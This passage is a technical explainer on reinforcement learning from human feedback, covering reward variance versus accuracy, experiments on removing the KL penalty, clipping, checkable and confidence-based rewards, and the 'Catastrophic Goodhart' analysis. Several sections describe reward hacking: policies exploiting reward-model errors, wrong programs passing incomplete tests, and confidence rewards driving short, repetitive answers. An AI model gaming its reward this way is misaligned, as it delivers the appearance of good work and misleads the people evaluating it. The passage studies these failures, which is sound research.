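$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

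where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on that prompt. The last expression is half the average squared difference between two responses drawn from the policy. Accuracy can be 100% while this variance is close to zero.

A simplified policy shows why low variance slows training. Suppose each response has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $\theta_y$ is then

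$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

If all the likely responses score close to the average, their slopes are small. An unlikely response may have a very different score, but its slope is also small because its probability is low. The squared slopes add up to at most the reward variance, so the gradient can't be larger than the standard deviation of the rewards. The KL penalty contributes nothing to the gradient at the start, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference. With low reward variance, the objective is therefore nearly flat where training begins.

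### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose the reference policy gives response A 60% of the time, response B 40% of the time, and response C about once in a million. B is the best and C the worst. Two reward models both rank them correctly and both use the full range from −1 to 1, but one puts A's score close to B's:

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0, 1, −1 | 0.9, 1, −1 |
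| Reward variance | 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| Slope for B at the start | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Probability of B after one step of size 1 | 52% | 41% |
| Probability of B in the optimal policy, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 64% |

Almost all of the narrow model's range separates C from the others, which doesn't help a policy that almost never writes C. Without a KL penalty, and with exact gradients, the policy would take ten times as long to reach any given probability of B. With a penalty, the policy would also have a different optimum, because the optimum depends on the ratio of the score difference to β. The low spread therefore slows training and also acts like a stronger penalty.

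In this example, multiplying the narrow model's scores by ten would remove both problems. But when Razin and colleagues scaled up the rewards in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, so when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise too.

### Three theorems about training speed

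The first theorem applies to any language model that uses a softmax to produce token probabilities. It gives a minimum time for raising the expected proxy or gold reward by a chosen amount. This minimum scales as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so a small gradient cannot quickly grow. High variance does not guarantee fast progress, since the theorem gives only a lower limit on the time.

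The second theorem is that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how fast the gold reward rises. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every response correctly but raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly. There is also one that raises it quickly despite getting almost every pair wrong, because it gives one excellent response a high score and gives all the others similar scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, this second model's accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. The time it needs to raise the gold reward is inversely proportional to the probability that the starting policy assigns to the excellent response.

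According to the third theorem, which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. Suppose each reward model gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the response one model scores highly can learn quickly from that model. It learns almost nothing from the other, which gives the same low score to all the responses the policy is likely to write.

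The second and third theorems assume the simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, and all three assume exact gradients. They also rely on extreme reward models that nobody would build, so they show what accuracy does not guarantee, not what usually happens. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This may be another reason why the improved reward models in the TÜLU study helped best-of-16 more than PPO, though that study did not measure reward variance.

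### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts had pairs of responses from the policy itself (on-policy) rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset (off-policy). A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking and reduced the spread.

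| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

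The researchers first rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of one over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total score variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. This share is only about a quarter for the gold reward. The rest is variation between prompts, which arises, for example, if every answer to an easy question scores well. This variation doesn't help the policy learn which response to prefer. The training algorithm, RLOO, compared the rewards of two sampled responses to each prompt, so anything that raised both equally cancelled out.

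With β = 0.05, the gold reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than under less accurate ones. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

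The team built the perfect reward model so that it gave almost no signal on half the prompts. The policy was in effect learning from the other half, which helps explain the result. The team found similar trends with other proportions and scaling factors, but a real reward model is unlikely to fail in this way.

The correlations also varied a good deal between experiments. Each figure below is the correlation, across the six reward models, between one of their properties and the rise in gold reward after half a pass through the training prompts. The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of response.

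| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The correlation for variance was 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in the others. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98, as one would expect if variance determines how fast the policy optimises the reward model and accuracy determines how much of that optimisation is useful. The combined measure did best in every experiment, although it was also weak in the last row, where the reward models had similar variances and differences in variance could therefore explain less. Each experiment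 used only six reward models, one of them deliberately weakened, so none of these correlations is precise.

More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. Reward models with a wider spread of scores improve the policy more per training step. Accuracy therefore matters more to a developer who must keep the KL distance small than to one who only has time for a short training run.

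### The fit between reward model and policy

Razin and colleagues then trained several policies against four public reward models. For the three policies of about one billion parameters, the rise in gold reward was:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
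| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model was different for each policy, as the third theorem allows, and the one with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, so training against it increased the reward it assigned the most. But gold reward rose the least, or nearly the least, because RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate on the policies' responses.

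For policies of about three billion parameters, the best reward model depended less on the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for all three policies, though for one of them its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. When the team repeated the smaller experiment with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, several differences were also smaller than the variation between runs. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, but these experiments don't show that it usually does.

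The two 2024–2025 studies differ on whether a developer should test a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own tended to lead to poor results and reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Testing on the policy's responses raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Their reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so a model that did well on one source of responses probably did well on others. The source is likely to matter more when reward models are trained on different kinds of text, as they usually are in practice.

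### What reward model benchmarks can predict

Without a benchmark, comparing reward models means training a policy with each candidate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that the result depends on the algorithm and its settings.

Which reward model scores best depends on the benchmark, however. *Think Twice* (2025) lists scores of 93.8 on RewardBench and 60.2 on the later RMB for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and 87.6 and 67.1 for the much smaller Internlm2-7b-reward.

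*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people instead of prompts from existing evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The paper reports a high correlation between benchmark scores and performance in both best-of-n and PPO. However, a high correlation across a wide range of reward models can still leave it uncertain which of the best few to use, and developers are likely to be choosing among those.

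Averaging may also hide the faults that matter most. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic scores, which emphasise a reward model's weaknesses, predict the trained policy's performance better than average scores do. This makes sense because in reinforcement learning, a policy that finds one serious error can exploit it on many prompts. In the earlier three-response example, the flawed reward model ranked A and B correctly and overrated only C, but that one error ruined the policy at low β.

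A published benchmark can't include the policy that a developer is about to train, but testing a reward model on that policy's responses takes little compute compared with a training run. Razin and colleagues estimated reward variance from only ten responses to each of 500 prompts, without preference labels. Measuring accuracy on the same responses does require trustworthy labels, preferably including comparisons between good and very good responses if the developer plans to use PPO. On the present evidence, accuracy on these responses deserves the most weight, because high reward variance only helps when the reward model favours better responses. Between two reward models of similar accuracy, the one with higher reward variance on the policy's responses is the better choice.

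## What happens when the KL penalty is weakened or removed

In the earlier experiments, human raters gave poor marks to the InstructGPT policy trained with β = 0, but Gao and colleagues found that unpenalised policies had the same gold reward as penalised ones at equal KL distance. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran a more direct test. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta, against one reward model with and without the penalty, and found that the penalty made little difference.

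### Removing the penalty from a 7-billion-parameter model

The SFT model and the reward model came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of tools, data and models for studying RLHF. The reward model was trained on human comparisons for 10,000 instructions, and PPO used another 20,000 instructions. A pool of three OpenAI models judged the quality of each policy's responses to 805 test instructions by comparing them with responses from text-davinci-003, which was also one of the judges.

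Full fine-tuning would have required eight large GPUs, and the researchers had two. They therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + λBA, where B and A are thin matrices and λ scales the correction. The researchers applied these corrections only to the attention layers, where each W in LLaMA 7B is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 8 they used, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers.

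The SFT model won 37.0% of comparisons. PPO raised this to 46.7% with the plain KL penalty, 47.5% with a clamped version that counts negative values as zero, and 48.2% with no penalty at all. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best result, 49.8%.

Optimising the reward without a penalty therefore gained 11.2 points. Adding the plain penalty reduced this gain by 1.5 points, whereas adding the Jensen–Shannon penalty increased it by 1.6, to 12.8. Even with the Jensen–Shannon penalty, reward optimisation accounts for 11.2 of the 12.8 points, or about seven eighths. If the penalty is added first, it contributes nothing, because a penalty without a reward would have kept the policy at 37.0%.

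The gain from the reward is far too large to be noise, but the differences between penalties could be noise. Each PPO figure averages three training runs, with standard errors of at most 0.3 points. These errors are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of test instructions, which is about 1.8 points for a single win rate. Comparisons between policies are more precise than a single win rate because all the policies answered the same instructions, but a gap of 0.7 or 1.5 points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

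Other limits make it hard to generalise. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges rank whole systems almost exactly as people do (a rank correlation of 0.98), but distinguishing two variants of one model is harder. Every run used β = 0.02. The win rates come from step 100, after the policy had written about 25,600 responses, and the penalty might matter more in a longer run. Most importantly, the team lacked the resources to fine-tune the whole model without a penalty. They suspect that LoRA itself restrained the policy, but say they would need that experiment to confirm it.

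The measured KL distances support the view that the penalty mostly changed how quickly the policy moved. By step 180, the unpenalised policy had moved six times as far as the one with the plain penalty, yet its win rate was still between 47% and 49%. Across all the runs, win rates peaked at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response) and then declined. A policy without a penalty reaches this range sooner, so its training must stop sooner, as in the gold-reward experiments. Sun and colleagues also recommend stopping early.

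They also tested factual accuracy, using biographies of 183 people. The share of correct facts was 39.7% for the SFT model, 39.4% for a LoRA policy with a KL penalty, and 38.4% for one without. AlpacaFarm's own PPO policy, which had a clamped penalty but no LoRA, scored 34.5% despite a respectable win rate of 46.7%. LoRA, which leaves most weights frozen, may thus have protected accuracy more than the penalty did, though the AlpacaFarm and LoRA policies also differed in training length.

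### What still restrains an unpenalised policy

The scale of the LoRA correction mattered more than the choice of penalty. Reducing λ from 8 to 1/8 lowered the win rate by about six points, presumably because the policy moved too little in the time available.

PPO's clipping limits how much the policy can change in each round of updates, but these changes compound. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can grow about sixfold in ten rounds, and a token that started at one in a million could be almost certain after 76. A small learning rate also limits how fast the policy changes, whereas early stopping limits the total change.

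He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, make the comparison precise by treating clipping and the reference penalty as two KL terms in one objective. If π_t is the policy at the start of a round and A is the advantage of a response, the new policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big).$$

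Here β sets the total strength of the penalty, and α sets how much of it pulls towards the original reference. Both KL terms average log-ratios over the same responses, so they combine into a single penalty whose reference is a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$.

The formula also shows where a long run ends. Suppose that each round reaches its optimum and that the scale of the reward stays fixed. After t rounds, the policy equals the reference policy multiplied by exp(c_t r) and rescaled, where r is the reward and

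$$c_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,c_t + \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

When α is positive, c approaches 1/(αβ), which gives the optimal policy for an ordinary reference penalty with a coefficient of αβ. The term for the previous policy only slows the approach. With α = 0.1, c has covered 65% of the distance after ten rounds. When α is zero, c grows by 1/β in every round, without limit. The same happens with Ackermann and colleagues' resets.

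Clipping therefore can't replace the reference penalty in a long experiment, although it can appear to in a short one such as Sun and colleagues'. If the reward model has errors that a policy far from the reference model can exploit, clipping only delays the exploitation.

He and colleagues first tested the idea by adding both KL terms to PPO. On a dialogue task, ordinary PPO, which has clipping and a reference penalty, beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons. The version with two KL terms won 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with it. The judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, also supplied the reward in the paper's main experiments, so the higher win rates may partly reflect better optimisation for that model's preferences.

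They then developed a simpler method, which fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to those with high advantage. With β fixed at 0.05, lowering α weakened the pull towards the reference and improved the results, as expected if that pull had been too strong. Responses also became longer. At α = 0, which removes the pull entirely, they were needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end-of-response token. With this judge as the reward, a small reference penalty worked better than none, although a large one limited the policy's improvement.

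### Why penalties with the same β can differ

Researchers who report removing the KL penalty have not all removed the same thing, because the penalty is an estimate that they compute in different ways. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The plain estimate is ℓ. Sun and colleagues also tried ½ℓ² and Schulman's alternative estimator, which in this notation is $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$.

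Their Jensen–Shannon version compares each of the two probabilities with their average, instead of with each other. Its value for any one token can't exceed ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35, however low that token's probability is under the reference policy.

The table shows the penalty each version gives for a single token, before multiplication by β. In the three cases, the token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, or rises from 0.008 to 0.8. The last column gives Sun and colleagues' win rates.

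| Penalty | Probability doubles | Probability halves | Probability rises 100-fold | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48.2% |
| Plain KL | 0.69 | −0.69 | 4.61 | 46.7% |
| Clamped KL | 0.69 | 0 | 4.61 | 47.5% |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 0.24 | 0.24 | 10.60 | 47.1% |
| Schulman's alternative | 0.19 | 0.31 | 3.62 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 49.8% |

Even when a token becomes a hundred times more likely, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is less than a tenth of the plain KL penalty. Its success may have nothing to do with the shape of the divergence, since a plain KL penalty with a much smaller β might have done just as well. An experiment with only one β can't rule that out.

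The effect also depends on where the penalty enters the training procedure. In InstructGPT and in Sun and colleagues' runs, it is part of the reward. A policy-gradient method then multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability of what the policy wrote. For the plain estimate, the average of this product is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ell\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

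Other recipes put the penalty in the loss as a separate term, and training differentiates the estimate directly. The average gradient of ℓ is then zero, because the gradients of log-probabilities cancel when averaged over a policy's own samples. Working through the same algebra for Schulman's alternative shows that each combination pushes the policy to reduce a different quantity:

| Estimate | As part of the reward | As a separate loss term |
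|---|---|---|
| ℓ | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | nothing, on average |
| $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

These results assume fresh samples from the current policy, so they are only approximate once PPO reuses a batch. They still help explain why Sun and colleagues saw the KL distance grow fast with Schulman's estimator in the reward, as it did with no penalty, even though that estimator is less noisy than the plain one. The two divergences in the lower middle cell are nearly equal when the policies are close, so their gradients almost cancel and the penalty hardly restrains the policy at first.

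The same estimator does restrain the policy when it is used in the loss, but it penalises the reverse divergence. This is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the reference produces often, and infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any of them.

By contrast, removing the plain log-ratio from a loss would probably change very little on any task, because it had almost no regularising effect. Someone who ran that experiment could easily mistake the result for evidence that RLHF doesn't need a KL penalty.

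### Varying the penalty with a learned reward

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, in effect did the opposite of Sun and colleagues, keeping the reference penalty and dropping the clipping. Their algorithm, KLQ, predicts the total reward that will follow from adding a token a to a text s. The prediction, Q, has a fixed form:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s)$$

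V(s) is the reward expected from the text so far. When a token leads to more reward than predicted, training raises Q, partly by making that token more probable. The formula is the closed-form optimum from earlier, rearranged and applied to single tokens. The penalty is built into the formula, since at β = 0 the policy drops out of it and can't learn anything. The paper proves that an idealised version of KLQ makes the same updates as a form of PPO with two KL penalties. With the experiments' settings, the penalty towards the previous policy has zero weight.

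Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarisation and dialogue, using both KLQ and ordinary PPO at a range of β values. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar KL distances. Reward didn't rise steadily with distance for either, and the researchers attributed most of the variation to noise. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred KLQ's responses at every β on both tasks. However, the evaluation used only 32 prompts per task, so each comparison has an 80% confidence interval of roughly ±11 points.

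The experiment is too noisy to identify the best β, but it suggests that RLHF can work without clipping if the reference penalty remains. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it can also work without the reference penalty if clipping remains, so either one alone may be enough in short runs.

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared KL penalty coefficients of β = 0.01 and β = 0 for translation between English and Chinese. It used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and needs no separate network to estimate expected reward. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty was a separate term in the loss, computed with Schulman's estimator. In three repetitions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the penalty kept responses shorter but had little effect on translation quality.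 Much of the improvement in quality came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much longer. The team therefore set β to 0 in its main runs.

This comparison measured quality with COMETKiwi, a metric trained on human judgements of translations. The same metric supplied the reward, so the comparison couldn't have detected overoptimisation. It shows only that the penalty didn't slow optimisation much. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a single pass through 13,130 examples also restrained the policy.

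The main runs are more informative about the reward, because Feng and colleagues changed it while keeping β at zero. One alternative reward was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores for English to Chinese, including those on XCOMET, a learned metric not used in training.

| Reward (β = 0) | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
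|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and COMETKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Changing the reward moved BLEU by up to 18 points and XCOMET by up to 9. Training on COMETKiwi raised XCOMET by almost 10 points but lowered BLEU by 8. The XCOMET gain suggests that the unpenalised policy probably learned to translate better, although COMETKiwi and XCOMET are both learned metrics and may make some of the same errors. A KL penalty could have limited the BLEU loss only by keeping the policy closer to the starting model, which would probably have reduced the XCOMET gain as well. Adding BLEU to the reward removed the BLEU loss and kept about two thirds of the XCOMET gain.

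### Rewards that a program can check

Developers of reasoning models have gone furthest in dropping the KL penalty. Three open projects from 2025, DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1, trained without it. They followed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. He et al. take such results as a sign that the need for a KL penalty depends on the task.

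Even if removing the penalty is safe when the reward is checkable, it may not be safe when the reward is a learned model of human preferences. One difference is that a checkable reward has a maximum. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in one attempt out of four, and the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The policy can earn the full reward by giving only the reference's correct answers, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is then log 4 ≈ 1.4 nats, and moving further away earns no more reward.

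GRPO also stops learning from a problem once every sampled answer is correct, because all the advantages are then zero. A learned reward model nearly always scores some responses slightly above others, so the policy keeps changing.

Moving away from the reference policy makes a learned reward model less reliable, but it needn't affect a program that compares final answers. Such a program works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar text, whereas the learned reward model in Dai and colleagues' experiment was much less accurate on responses that its training data didn't cover.

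Checkers do make mistakes. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set whose builders filtered out wrong maths solutions with GPT-4o mini instead of a rule. This raised the share of solutions kept from 25% to 73%, which suggests that the rule had been rejecting many correct answers. Rejecting correct answers wastes training data, but a policy can't exploit such errors to earn reward for bad work. Incomplete test suites are more dangerous, because a wrong program can pass every test.

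Finally, a maths benchmark measures almost the same thing as the reward. It does not measure whether the reasoning is readable or the tone is appropriate, so a policy trained without the KL penalty can get worse at both without scoring lower. InstructGPT's raters judged the whole response, which may partly explain why they disliked the policy trained with β = 0.

The success of penalty-free training on maths and code is therefore good evidence that the reward is important. It agrees with the three-response example, where lowering β was harmless once the reward model's error had been corrected. But we can infer little from it about how far a policy can move when the reward still contains such errors.

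### Rewards from the model's own confidence

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much the reward matters when there is no KL penalty. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, with no penalty in any run. In one run, the reward came from running the code against tests. In four others, it came from the model's confidence, on the theory that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. One of these rewards, for example, was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response.

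With tests as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose steadily to 15.4% at step 100. One of the four confidence rewards did better at first, reaching 16.6% at step 30, but accuracy then levelled off or declined with all four, and the worst had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. With the confidence rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, compared with about 5,300 with tests. Responses also became much more repetitive, because short, repetitive answers easily earn a high confidence reward.

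Some of the early gain may have come from the evaluation's limit of about 8,000 tokens, since shorter answers are more likely to fit within it. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit, the run with tests scored 17.9% at step 80, against 14.7% for the best confidence reward.

Starting model, algorithm and β were the same in all five runs, so the missing penalty alone can't explain the collapse. But a penalty might have changed how the confidence runs developed, and the objective gives some idea of how. If responses have a fixed length of T tokens and the reward is their average log-probability, the penalised reward is

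$$\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \left(\frac{1}{T} - \beta\right)\log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If β is smaller than 1/T, the first term rewards the policy for putting all its probability on one response, and the penalty can't prevent collapse. If β is larger, the optimal policy raises the reference's probabilities to the power β/(β − 1/T) and rescales them. For 1,000-token responses, the threshold is β = 0.001. At β = 0.002, the optimal policy squares the reference's probabilities and rescales them, which makes it more predictable than the reference but doesn't reduce it to a single response.

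GRPO complicates this because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group. As the responses become more alike, their rewards move closer together, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation magnifies the differences that remain, so the threshold for β rises during training. A fixed penalty that is strong enough at the start may become too weak later and only delay the collapse.

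## Reward errors that a KL limit does not contain

A KL limit restricts how far the policy moves, but even a small move can be harmful or useless if the reward model badly misjudges the responses that become more likely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if a reward model's errors are extreme enough, even a very tight KL limit does not stop the policy from exploiting them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

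### One badly overrated response

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response of average quality once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above the average. A new policy gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. If q is the response's probability under the reference policy and α its probability under the new one, the KL distance is

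$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

For q = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, this comes to 0.15 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two samples. The expected proxy reward rises by 10 points and the true reward doesn't change.

The move adds little to the KL divergence because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses. The response has become ten million times more likely, but the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16, and the policy gives this response one time in a hundred, so it contributes about 0.16 nats.

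### Heavy and light tails

A single overrated response can add only a limited amount of proxy reward. The gain can be unlimited only if scores have no upper bound and high scores don't become rare too quickly. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive a. A distribution where this probability is 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

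Kwa and colleagues build their policy as follows. Shift the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, then choose a target gain c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale down the rest. The boosted responses all score more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

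$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises. For c = 10, the exact costs are:

| Threshold t | Share of responses moved above t | KL if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ | KL if the chance is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
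| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

The argument carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response, and any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some token-by-token policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, policies at a tiny KL distance can raise the proxy reward without limit while barely changing the true reward. Raising β doesn't help, because for a heavy-tailed reward the sum Z(x) in the closed-form optimum is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

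The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL distance would both keep growing, and then the true reward might rise too. They are more worried about controllers that hold the KL distance at a target. Under a fixed budget, a policy that already exploits errors can gain more proxy reward by making its rare extreme responses more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

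Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true reward. When the score is the true reward plus an independent error, the exponential factor in the closed-form optimum splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the true reward rises just as it would with a perfect reward model. Suppose both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, the expected true reward rises by 2 with or without the error, but the error doubles the KL distance from 2 nats to 4. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise its expected value indefinitely.

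This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A total score above 5 then comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error more than 10,000 times as often as from an excellent response. The paper says that the true reward approaches zero as the score selected for increases. For the normal distribution, the limit is actually 1, but either way the true reward stops improving.

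The difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also matters without a KL term. If a system keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the errors are independent of the true reward and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually leaves the average true reward no higher than at the start. Commenters on the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* questioned both conditions. One expected error and true reward to be about equally heavy-tailed, and thought that almost any outcome was possible without independence.

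### Measurements on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

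Sampling reveals little about very rare responses, so the researchers also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain 0.026 points on average. The policy in the invented example above gained 10 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

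These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models tested. But 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss a response that occurs once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The test also measured scores, while the theory is about errors, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Light-tailed errors wouldn't cause overoptimisation if they were independent of true quality. If errors are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for overoptimisation is that the errors depend on true quality, so that responses the reward model greatly overrates also tend to be bad. This happens in the earlier three-response example. The largest error was only 8 points, but it fell on the worst response, and the policy became worse than the reference after moving 3 nats from it. This kind of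 error takes more KL to cause harm than a heavy-tailed one, but the harm can be greater.

### What chi-squared divergence charges

Several researchers have proposed replacing or supplementing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

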